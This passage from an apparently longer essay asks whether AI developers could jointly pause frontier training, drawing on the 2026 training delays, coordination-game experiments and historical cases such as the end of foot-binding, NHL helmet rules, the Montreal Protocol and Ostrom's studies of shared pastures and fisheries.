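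A delay also loses more progress when progress is faster. METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay used to. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times puts the equivalent delay at about 8 to 18 weeks. Some of the loss is recoverable, because smaller-scale research continued and a better-protected model may need less repair later.

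An actor loses even less when its rivals also pause. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training in August, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. They had no agreement to do this; each was responding to its own incidents. Other developers were still free to continue training.

Revenue is harder to interpret. Anthropic's sales grew more slowly in the third quarter than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that users disliked some of Anthropic's recent models, that its Fable model raised concerns about data retention, and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Sales may also dip in the summer. The halt to new features could have contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from the others. Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had the better quarter, but OpenAI had paused training too, so comparing the two companies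 does not help much.

*Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning that Amodei's essay put the delay in the headlines. MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is not evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic had also already disclosed, in its prospectus of 26 October, that it had postponed training a new base model for more than a month. Its record listing still went ahead the following month. Anthropic could therefore raise a very large sum despite a known delay of this length, though the delay may have lowered the price that investors were willing to pay.

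The products earning money that autumn were also largely unaffected. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing, though it held back some newer models from general release until it had better safeguards against misuse. A delay in pretraining affects what a company can sell months later, so its full cost would not yet have appeared in the accounts.

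In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, but he gives no overall figure. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

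The companies also had reasons to pause whether or not their rivals followed. A developer whose agents break into other companies' computers faces lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of customers, and one whose weights are stolen loses its lead to the thief. Suppose a developer would lose 3 units of value in progress by pausing briefly, but would reduce its expected losses from these risks by 4. It should pause even if it is certain that nobody will join it. So although leading firms sometimes paused alone, this does not show that they would accept a loss in the hope of starting a joint stop.

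### Could a short stop start a longer one?

An actor can limit its loss by stopping briefly and resuming if nobody follows. If it would lose 30 by stopping alone for a year, and the loss is proportional to time, it would lose about 3.5 in six weeks. If it would gain 10 from a joint stop, it needs to be only about 26 per cent sure that the others will follow for the short stop to be worthwhile, compared with 75 per cent for the full year. Leading developers are best placed to try this because, like Alexis, they have reserves. thezvi puts Anthropic's funds before its listing at $131 billion.

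For this to work, the others must be able to see that the actor has stopped. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival that wanted to match the delay could not easily check how long it was or how much research had continued. The same objection applies to the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

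Amodei has a different reason to expect other companies to follow. He asks new recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This pressure could make others more likely to follow, but it is strongest for practices that require little sacrifice and appeal to staff. A long delay requires a larger sacrifice and may not attract researchers who want to work on the most capable models. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI published a statement that supported limits but included no numerical threshold or timetable.

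A long stop could also do a company more harm than several short ones put together. A leading developer that stops for six weeks may lose only part of its lead, but over a year it could fall behind, lose customers and researchers, and find it harder to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate the development of its own models. A company has some reason to overstate such risks to investors, since it faces legal penalties for leaving them out. The pauses of 2026 did not test the warning, because no developer stopped all its work for long enough.

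## Do people in experiments get stuck in this way?

The companies that paused in 2026 had several reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which one was decisive. Experimenters can remove most of these reasons by paying people so that everybody earns the most when all cooperate, nobody gains by cheating, and there are no terms to argue about. If a group still fails to cooperate, its members' doubts about each other are enough to explain the failure.

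### Paid by the lowest effort

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1990. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes how each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times his or her own effort. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30. If all chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

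This is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort instead of two. High effort corresponds to stopping, because it is worthwhile only if everybody does it. A student gains nothing by cheating, since dropping from 7 to 6 while the rest stay at 7 loses the student 10 cents.

The groups failed anyway. In all seven sessions, somebody chose 1 in every round after the third, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1. When the experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately and 96 per cent did by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84 per cent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood which outcome was best and had just seen the group do far better, but this did not give them enough confidence to take the risk again.

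The threshold from the previous section shows why group size matters so much here. A student choosing between 7 and 1 stands to gain 60 cents if all the others choose 7, and to lose 60 cents if anyone chooses 1, so an even chance that all the others choose 7 is enough to justify choosing it. With one partner, the student needs to be 50 per cent sure of that person, but in a group of 15 the student needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the 14 others, if they choose independently.

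*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several versions of this game. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

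There were only 14 groups of eight or more, but not one of them did better than the minimum.

The players in the table kept the same partner throughout, which helped them a great deal. In the 1990 experiment, players who changed partners every round did not reliably reach the best outcome. With a lasting partner, a player can choose 7 at a loss for a round or two to show what is possible, and earn the money back later. *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), reports that Clark and Sefton found the same effect in an ordinary stag hunt. In the first round, 60 per cent of players took the risky option if they knew they would keep their partner, compared with 30 per cent if they knew they would not.

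### Large groups that began small

Weber suspected that large organisations manage to coordinate because most of them begin small. To test this, he used the same game with every payment reduced by 40 cents, so a player who chose 7 alone could lose 30 cents in a round. Five control groups of 12 people played for 12 rounds. Other groups began with two players and grew to 12 over 22 rounds, on a schedule everybody knew in advance. In some of these growing groups, newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in each earlier round, while in others they had waited in a different room and knew none of these results.

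None of the control groups or the groups with uninformed newcomers settled on anything above the lowest effort. Several of the groups with informed newcomers did, and some held the highest effort with all 12 people playing. Informing newcomers of the history also matters to the existing members, because if they are unsure what a newcomer expects, they have reason to lower their own effort before the newcomer has acted. In Weber's model, a group that grows slowly does at least as well as one that grows fast.

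This result is encouraging for an agreement that starts with a few members and admits others later. But in this experiment, the people who had not yet joined could do no harm, because they only waited and received a fixed payment. When rivals outside an agreement are still competing, the first two members can fall behind them however well they cooperate with each other. The experiment is closer to new firms entering an industry where restraint is already normal.

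### What free talk changes

Players in all these groups had to guess what the others would do. In a stag hunt that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran in 1992, two players who both took the risky option scored 1,000 points each. A player who took the safe option scored 800 whatever the other did, and one who took the risk alone scored nothing. Taking the risk therefore made sense only for a player who was at least 80 per cent sure that the other would too. Failure to coordinate was widespread when neither player could send a message. It was still substantial when only one could, and disappeared when both could.

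Blume and Ortmann let players send free messages in the lowest-effort game and in a related game where pay depends on the group's median effort. Players could say only which effort they intended to choose, and they didn't have to stick to it. Devetag and Ortmann report that many players still chose the highest effort from the start, and the groups quickly converged on it.

Talk is less reliable when a player who plans to play safe still wants others to take the risk. Suppose the safe option in the game with 1,000 points earns 900 points if the other player takes the risk and 700 if not. A player who plans to play safe then gains 200 points by persuading the other to take the risk. The economist Robert Aumann suggested that players should put little trust in a promise made in this situation, and two later experiments supported him. Rival firms are often in the same position. A developer that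 plans to continue would usually gain if the others stopped, so it has reason to promise to stop even though it doesn't intend to. Being able to check promises helps, as players in experiments by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich coordinated even better when others could catch them lying.

Weber cites two studies in which large groups still found it difficult to coordinate even when they could communicate. One explanation is that common knowledge is harder to create in a large group. Another experiment in the survey let players leave advice for the people who came after them. Better advice led to more success, particularly when it was common knowledge.

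Charging people to play can also help. Groups overcame the problem completely when experimenters auctioned the right to play or charged a fixed price. A player who pays more than low effort could earn shows that they expect the others to choose high effort.

In experiments that included a pre-registered replication, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, found that groups whose members already felt closer to each other were more likely to reach the better outcomes in this type of game. The main reason was what members expected of each other, not how much they cared about each other's earnings.

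### Do the payoffs predict who gets stuck?

If doubt about others causes the failures, people should hunt stag more often in games where doing so requires less confidence in the partner. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) tested this with 70 students, who each played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. Two players who both hunted stag got 90 points each, and two who both hunted hare got 60. The games differed in the number of points for hunting stag alone and for hunting hare while the partner hunted stag. Four of the games show the range.

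| Points for stag alone | Points for hare alone | Confidence needed | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 10 | 25 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 65 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 10 | 85 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

The prediction holds on average, and more strongly as people gain experience. Even in the most dangerous game, four in ten players try to cooperate in the first round, but most of them give up when their partners don't cooperate.

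Individual groups are much harder to predict. In the second game, the rate of stag hunting rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another, with the same points and instructions. Dal Bó and colleagues also analysed eight earlier experiments with 970 players and found sessions where everybody ended up hunting stag even though hare was risk dominant. Paying some students in lottery tickets, which is meant to cancel out differences in taste for risk, barely changed their behaviour.

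The size of the joint gain also seems to matter, even when the threshold is the same. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, compares two games in which a player needs to be 54 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag before doing so is worthwhile. In the game with the larger gap between joint success and joint failure, 81 per cent hunted stag in the first round and 88 per cent by round 75. In the other, the share fell from 64 to 50 per cent. Silva finds the same tendency in data from ten experiments. People may be more confident that others will try for a common gain when it is large. If so, a group that agrees that its practice does great harm has a better chance of stopping than the threshold implies.

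### Is failure the exception?

Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, in and outside the laboratory. They note that the early experiments used unusually difficult conditions, and that later researchers found many ways to help groups succeed. Besides talk, lasting partners and slow growth, these include a less tempting safe option, a smaller loss if the risky choice fails, smaller steps between effort levels, and a rule that lets the group succeed despite a few low choices.

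More time can also help if it reduces the loss from each failed attempt. Berninghaus and Ehrhart spread roughly the same total earnings over more rounds, so a single try at high effort cost less. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* reports that only one of six groups reached the best outcome in a ten-round version, while five of six did with longer play. This supports several short trial stops rather than one long one, provided that a failed trial does no lasting damage.

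In another experiment, groups of eight played 75 slightly different stag hunts. In each game, the safe option paid a random fraction of the best outcome. By the last ten rounds, players chose stag about 90 per cent of the time even when the safe option paid more than half as much. Devetag and Ortmann take this as strong evidence against the view that coordination failure is common. They suggest that changing the game kept players from learning from bad experiences and led them to look for a general principle.

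"Exception", though, is a judgement about how much help is available, not a count of how often real groups fail. Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that the existing experiments can hardly settle how widespread failure is. They argue that real life usually offers the aids that make groups succeed, such as conversation and repeated dealings. Those aids have no drawbacks in a laboratory, but among competitors, conversation may be illegal or give away secrets, and a failed attempt may be hard to repeat.

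### When the group has to avert a loss

The games so far reward cooperation. Many agreements to stop are instead meant to prevent a disaster, and often nobody knows how much restraint that would take. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student began with €31 and could contribute up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Students first proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of them binding, and then contributed once.

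Suppose the other nine contribute 15 chips each. The tenth student spends €6 to do the same, which brings the total to 150. By contributing nothing, the student would save the €6 but lose €15 in the disaster, plus 75 cents from the missing chips. So each student does best to contribute if the others do. If nobody else contributes, one student cannot reach 150 and does best to keep the money. There are two equilibria, and each student ends up with €32.50 if everyone contributes 15 chips and €16 if nobody contributes.

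If the number of chips needed is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. Together with the usual 5 cents, this means an expensive chip brings its buyer 20 cents and the group €2, but costs the buyer €1. The group would do best to contribute all 200 chips, which would leave each student with €30. But each student would gain by holding back, so the uncertainty has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

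The groups behaved very differently in the two situations. The amounts in the table are averages for a whole group of ten. The experimenters also tested versions in which the size of the loss was uncertain.

| | Averted the loss | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 8 of 10 groups | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
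| Only the threshold uncertain | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

With a known threshold, 98 per cent of the students contributed at least what they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one person gave far less than promised. With an uncertain threshold, students proposed more and pledged slightly more, but most broke their pledges. Their questionnaire answers suggest that many used proposals to encourage others to give. Free riding was only partial, since more than a third gave exactly their ten cheap chips, but that was never enough.

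With the payoffs above, a little uncertainty about the threshold gives a student no reason to hold back an expensive chip. If the group aims for the top of the range, this is true as long as the range extends no more than about 8 chips either side of 150. Holding back one expensive chip would then raise the expected loss by at least 95 cents, and adding the lost 5 cents cancels the saving. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour does change sharply around it.

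A later experiment with repeated rounds, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave some groups a warning partway through. A warning that placed the threshold within 10 per cent raised contributions to about the level of groups that knew the threshold from the start, but one accurate to within 30 per cent did little. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some studies find an advantage in knowing the odds over knowing nothing, while others do not.

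Rivals cannot solve this problem just by agreeing on a limit. Slightly exceeding a limit that negotiators chose does not bring the disaster, so rivals lack the fear that kept the students cooperating. As Barrett and Dannenberg observe of the climate talks, only a threshold determined by science would be credible. No one can yet say how capable an AI system would have to be before it became catastrophically dangerous. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference to the students, so better measurements of where the danger begins might do more for an agreement than stronger warnings about how large the loss would be.

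### Role-playing an AI race

Some researchers have studied AI races by asking people to act them out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 facilitated sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024. Participants play governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races destabilised the simulated world, and that international agreements often emerged but were hard to make robust. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises repeatedly changed the course of events.

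A game like this includes features that laboratory experiments leave out, such as players who have different aims, compete in several ways and must work out terms for themselves. It can reveal moves that a theorist would not have thought of, or a point at which talks tend to break down. But it cannot show how often a real race would end in agreement, because participants who play heads of government do what they imagine such people would do, and lose no money or office if the agreement collapses. Someone who has read about arms races may start one because the role seems to require it.

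The facilitators' choices matter just as much. In any such game, someone has to decide how fast the technology advances, how likely an unsafe system is to cause a disaster, and whether inspectors would catch a cheat. If the rules make haste dangerous, repeated bad endings mostly reflect the rules. The 43 sessions are also not independent tests, because their lessons come from the people who ran them. To separate the effects of the players' behaviour from those of the design, researchers would need to run otherwise identical sessions with one rule changed, for example with and without inspections.

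At the other extreme, the 2026 experiment on falling behind had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices were simple enough to analyse, but each pair faced no other competitors and had no treaty to negotiate, so the experiment cannot show whether more competitors or better talks would have changed the result.

### Which obstacles the experiments isolate

The lowest-effort game isolates the cost of stopping alone. It shows that this cost can keep a large group from reaching the good outcome even when the payments guarantee that everybody prefers it. Because the experimenter sets those preferences through the payments, the game is not evidence about whether the members of a real group want to stop. The threshold experiment adds a temptation to free ride and shows what makes that temptation return.

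These experiments involve almost no negotiation. Players either cannot communicate or can send free messages in a few seconds. They also rarely have anything to negotiate about. In Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, all ten members had the same money and faced the same loss, so 15 chips each was the obvious division, and about half of the students in the groups with a known threshold gave exactly that. If some members had been richer or had less to lose, they might have disagreed about what was fair, as countries do over emissions. Unequal rivals would therefore probably not match the high success rate of the groups with a known threshold.

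The experiments also leave out competition on several factors, although one result suggests that it could matter. Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students only one of the 16 stag hunts to play. In the game that required 62 per cent confidence, only a fifth of those playing all 16 games at once chose stag in the last round, but among those playing it alone, the share choosing stag rose over time to a high level. The researchers wondered whether the larger set was too complicated, but a single game with five options produced much the same behaviour as one with two. People seem to carry caution between situations they face at the same time. However, the 16 games were separate, and success in one brought no advantage in the next, whereas a company that gives up speed may also lose the investors and staff it needs to compete on everything else.

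## How have other groups managed to stop together?

Outside the laboratory, people who want to stop face unequal stakes, rivals beyond the group and disputes over terms all at once, yet some groups have stopped. Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet, and hockey players started wearing helmets. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and some villages have sustained shared pastures and fisheries for centuries. In each case, something removed a factor from the competition, made an agreement easier to reach, or reduced the loss from stopping before others did.

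### Foot-binding in China

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound the feet of young girls. Someone, usually the mother, bent the smaller toes under the sole and kept the foot tightly wrapped for years, so it stayed only a few inches long. This was very painful, and infections could kill. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains the practice as a convention. Parents believed that a girl needed bound feet for a proper marriage, so even some who thought binding useless did it to their daughters. A family that stopped alone expected to ruin its daughter's prospects.

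There is little direct evidence of what most parents wanted. Mackie has better evidence for female genital cutting, which he considers a convention of the same kind. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60 per cent of the women said the practice should end, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their own daughters. At least a quarter of the women therefore gave both answers, as one would expect of people who would stop only if others did.

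Imperial bans on foot-binding in 1665 and 1847 failed. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. National societies took up the pledge in the 1890s, and one of them eventually had 300,000 members. They also told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet, and explained the advantages of natural feet. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

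If Mackie is right, the pledge worked by reducing the loss from stopping early, because daughters from families that stopped together could marry sons from the other families in the group.

### Promising on condition that others promise

A conditional commitment can reduce that loss further. This example uses invented numbers but has the same shape as one of Mackie's diagrams. In a district of 101 families whose children marry each other, a family's payoff depends on how many of the other 100 have stopped binding their daughters' feet. Binding is worth more when fewer other families do it, because a daughter with bound feet then stands out.

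| Other families that have stopped | Payoff from binding | Payoff from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 44 | 11 | 14 |
| 100 | 25 | 70 |

All would be better off if all stopped, but a family that stops alone loses 30. A conditional commitment gets round this in four steps:

1. An organiser asks families to sign a promise to stop, which takes effect only when 45 have signed.
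2. Until then, those who have signed carry on as before. If too few others sign, a family gets 0 instead of losing 30, so it can sign without being confident of the others.
3. When the forty-fifth family signs, all the promises take effect together. Each member now has 44 others with it and gets 14. It would get only 11 by going back to binding, so it has no reason to break its promise.
4. Each family outside the group sees at least 45 others that have stopped and does better to join them. In the end all 101 stop, and each gets 70.

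The minimum has to be high enough. If it were 36, each member would get 5, which is better than the 0 it got before. But a member that went back to binding would get 8.75, and an outsider would have no reason to join. In Mackie's diagram, the temptation to break the pledge disappears only when stopping is as good for a family as binding, which in this example takes 40 others. His text puts this point earlier, as soon as members are better off than they used to be. The promise about sons helps to reduce the temptation, because a family that secretly binds its daughter's feet loses the chance to marry her to a member's son.

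Persuasion can also close the gap. Suppose a campaign convinces people that foot-binding is worth 5 less than they thought and natural feet 5 more. If 35 others stop, a member then gets 10 by stopping too and 3.75 by binding, so a group of 36 holds together and attracts the rest.

If the minimum number of signatures is too high, a few reluctant families can block the agreement. Families with daughters of binding age will also go on binding while signatures are collected. Even though signing carries no risk, a conditional promise can still fail if each family would rather let others make up the number, as in the models of treaty participation discussed earlier.

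### Did the pledges end foot-binding?

Later interviews cast doubt on parts of Mackie's account. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) draws on interviews that the anthropologists Hill Gates, Laurel Bossen and Melissa Brown conducted with 7,314 rural women. Almost all the women (99 per cent) had married, although only 66 per cent of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. In most regions, with Sichuan the main exception, women with bound feet were no more likely than others to marry into a wealthier household.

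But a convention depends on what people believe, so mothers could have been afraid to stop footbinding even if they were wrong about its effect on marriage. More than a third of the women linked footbinding to marriage, and Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that their mothers probably did too.

The timing is a bigger problem for the theory. In *Female Genital Cutting*, a later account of it, Mackie dates the end of foot-binding for the vast majority to 1911. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analysed interviews with about 7,500 inland women, mostly born between 1905 and 1942, and found that 57 per cent had had their feet bound at some time. In one Yunnan county, the share was still above 80 per cent among girls born in the early 1940s.

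Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips suggest an economic explanation for foot-binding. Girls who made handicrafts for sale were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet as girls who did not, though only 1.05 times in Sichuan. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates argue that binding made young girls sit still and work with their hands. Once railways and better roads brought cheap factory cloth to rural markets, home spinning lost its value, and so did binding. If this is right, each family could stop when binding no longer helped it earn money, without coordinating with others.

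These findings do not settle what happened in the coastal cities, where foot-binding ended first and no comparable surveys exist. Girls who had heard of a government ban were no less likely to have bound feet, but this does not show that pledges were ineffective. Mackie acknowledges that the women Gates interviewed had hardly ever encountered the campaign directly, but he sees the two explanations as complementary, since families weighed a better marriage against the need for heavy labour.

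County data support the idea that marriage competition and the need for women's labour both mattered, at least for the spread of foot-binding. In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023) found more binding where more men could rise through the civil service exams, which increased competition for successful husbands. They found less where the land suited rice better than wheat, because rice needed more of women's labour. The pledges may well have helped end foot-binding in the cities, but cheap cloth probably did more to end it in much of the countryside.

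Villages in Senegal provide a more direct test of pledging. Mackie predicted in 1996 that public pledges could help end female genital cutting. The next year, Malicounda Bambara, a village of about 3,000 people who had not heard of his theory, publicly gave it up after women in the village took a course that covered health. The people of Keur Simbara, a much smaller village, wanted to follow but decided they first had to consult relatives in ten other villages. Mackie points out that they had recognised the need to include the families with whom they married. In February 1998, representatives of thirteen villages with 8,000 people together declared an end to the practice. But a declaration does not prove that every family stopped, and later reviews of programmes against the practice found slow progress.

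### Hockey helmets

The hockey players who privately favoured a helmet rule got one in August 1979, when the National Hockey League (NHL) made helmets compulsory for new players. Players who had signed a professional contract before June 1979 could sign a waiver and play without one. The last player to do so, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997.

About 70 per cent of players already wore helmets when the league introduced its rule, so the rule finished a change that was well under way. Many newcomers had grown used to helmets in junior, college and European leagues. So many players would probably not have chosen to wear one if going without had been a large advantage. For most of them, the problem seems to have been closer to a stag hunt, in which each player who put on a helmet made it less embarrassing for the next to do so.

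Because the rule required all new players to wear helmets, none of them could gain an edge or a reputation for courage by going without. The waiver for veterans also made the rule easier to agree on, since those who disliked helmets had nothing to oppose and most of the players it would eventually bind had not yet joined the league. However, it also made the change slow. If 30 per cent of players went without helmets and a fifth of those remaining retired each year, the share would still be about 10 per cent after five years. The NHL phased in mandatory visors the same way in 2013, when nearly three-quarters of players already wore them.

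### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. By the mid-1980s, many governments wanted to limit CFCs, but if a country acted alone, its manufacturers could lose sales to foreign rivals. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and its chemical companies did not want further limits unless their competitors faced them too.

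In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Four features made this less risky:

- **Minimum participation.** The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven ratifications by parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. This was a conditional commitment, weighted so that a group of small users could not set it off.
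- **Trade restrictions.** Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them.
- **Payments.** Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. It began with $160 million for three years, and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined. Both did so by 1992.
- **Substitutes.** Chemical companies could develop other gases for most uses, and the prospect of regulation gave them a reason to do so. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

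The trade restrictions made it more expensive to stay out as others joined. Suppose a country saves 6 a year by staying out of the treaty but loses 0.2 in trade for each member. With 20 members, the country loses only 4 and stays out. With 40, it loses 8 and does better to join.

Governments later tightened the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs. Rich countries had to end nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty by 2009, and production fell almost to nothing within about 20 years of the first limits.

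The United States, the largest user, also had an unusually strong incentive to act alone. In 1988, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $1 trillion, even if no other country joined. A manufacturer that stopped alone could still lose money, however. The treaty mostly had to bring in countries with less to gain and reassure companies that their rivals would face the same limits.

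Some people cheated on the CFC ban. After 2012, monitoring stations detected more of one banned CFC in the atmosphere than known sources could explain, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen again by 2019. Atmospheric measurements made it possible to detect the breach without inspecting every factory.

### Pastures, fisheries and groundwater

Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources like Hardin's pasture, where each user gains by taking more. In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. Neighbours can easily check this, and no one has to negotiate a quota for each family.

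In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers used to fight over the best spots to set their nets. After a decade of trial and error, they agreed on a list of spots and drew lots for where each boat would start. Each day the boats moved along by one spot, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. A fisher who took someone else's spot would usually meet its rightful user there. The fishers no longer had to compete over location, and they could enforce the arrangement themselves with little effort.

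Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people contribute is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. Those who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches.
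6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets the users organise themselves.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

Even small penalties can reassure people. Someone who pays a modest fine learns that the monitors are watching, and can be more confident that others are not getting away with cheating.

Each group in Ostrom's main study was within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 members. *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance* (McGinnis, 2011), an essay on communities that govern themselves, cites her finding that a larger group with similar interests may cooperate more easily than a small divided one. It also distinguishes what it takes to set up an institution from what it takes to use it. A group that already has a council, a court or a trade association can skip much of the setup.

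Ostrom's account of groundwater near Los Angeles shows how a court can help. Landowners and cities were pumping water faster than rain replaced it, and they had an incentive to pump more because their legal rights depended on past use. Pasadena sued the other users of the Raymond Basin. A judge might have imposed the heaviest cuts on any of the 32 parties, so sharing the cuts became a better prospect than failing to agree. Within six months, all but two had signed a plan to reduce everyone's pumping by the same proportion. In the West Basin, which had nearly 500 parties, a final settlement took 16 years.

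### Which cases people remember

An attempt to copy these settlements failed in San Bernardino County, which was much larger. Ostrom's work includes several failures, but most lists of solved collective action problems leave failures out. Suppose 100 groups try to stop something and 10 succeed. If historians write about 8 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, a reader will think that nearly half of such attempts work. Some successes are temporary, like the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired after 14 years. McGinnis warns that success in self-government is "by no means automatic" and that well-organised groups can pass their costs on to others.

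The cases also had advantages that many groups lack. The table compares these cases with an agreement to slow the development of the most capable AI systems.

| | Authority over all members | Cheap substitute | Visible compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-binding | Yes, but its early bans failed | Natural feet, and later factory cloth | Yes |
| Hockey helmets | The league | Helmets were cheap | Yes, to everyone at the game |
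| Montreal Protocol | None, though members could restrict trade | For most uses | Partly, through trade records and air samples |
| Ostrom's commons | Users' own bodies, sometimes with a court | Seldom | Usually, to neighbours |
| Slowing frontier AI | None across countries | Not for the most capable systems | Partly, since data centres are easier to see than what runs in them |

The commons show that a group can stop without a cheap substitute if its members can watch each other, and the Montreal Protocol shows that countries can stop without a common authority. But each of the four groups had at least one of these three advantages, and AI comes closest to having none.

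### What AI developers could borrow

AI development shares some useful features with these cases. There are fewer leading developers than there were fishers in Alanya, and they rely on a small number of chip makers. Developers could sign a commitment that takes effect only once the signatories hold, say, four-fifths of the world's advanced computing power. A treaty could also restrict chip sales to countries that haven't joined, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. That threat would be weaker against China, because the United States already withholds many advanced chips from it.

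Governments could also start with a modest limit and tighten it later, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone negotiators had a measurable target and about 20 years, and Alanya's fishers could make mistakes for a decade because a bad season did not destroy the fishery. AI developers may not have as much time, and inspectors still have no way to detect a secret training run as air samples can detect banned ozone-depleting gases.

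The lack of a substitute may be harder to overcome. A refrigerator maker could switch to another gas and sell much the same refrigerator. An AI developer that stopped making its models more capable could still make them cheaper or more reliable, but that would not replace the advantage of having the best model. The closest equivalent to another gas would be a safer way to build equally capable systems, but nobody can yet promise one.

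AI developers also cannot copy the hockey league's waiver. The league could exempt its veterans because they put mainly themselves at risk and would soon retire. The established AI companies build the most capable systems. They would easily accept a rule that bound only newcomers, but it would leave most of the danger in place and protect them from competition.

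## Do AI developers and governments all want to slow down?

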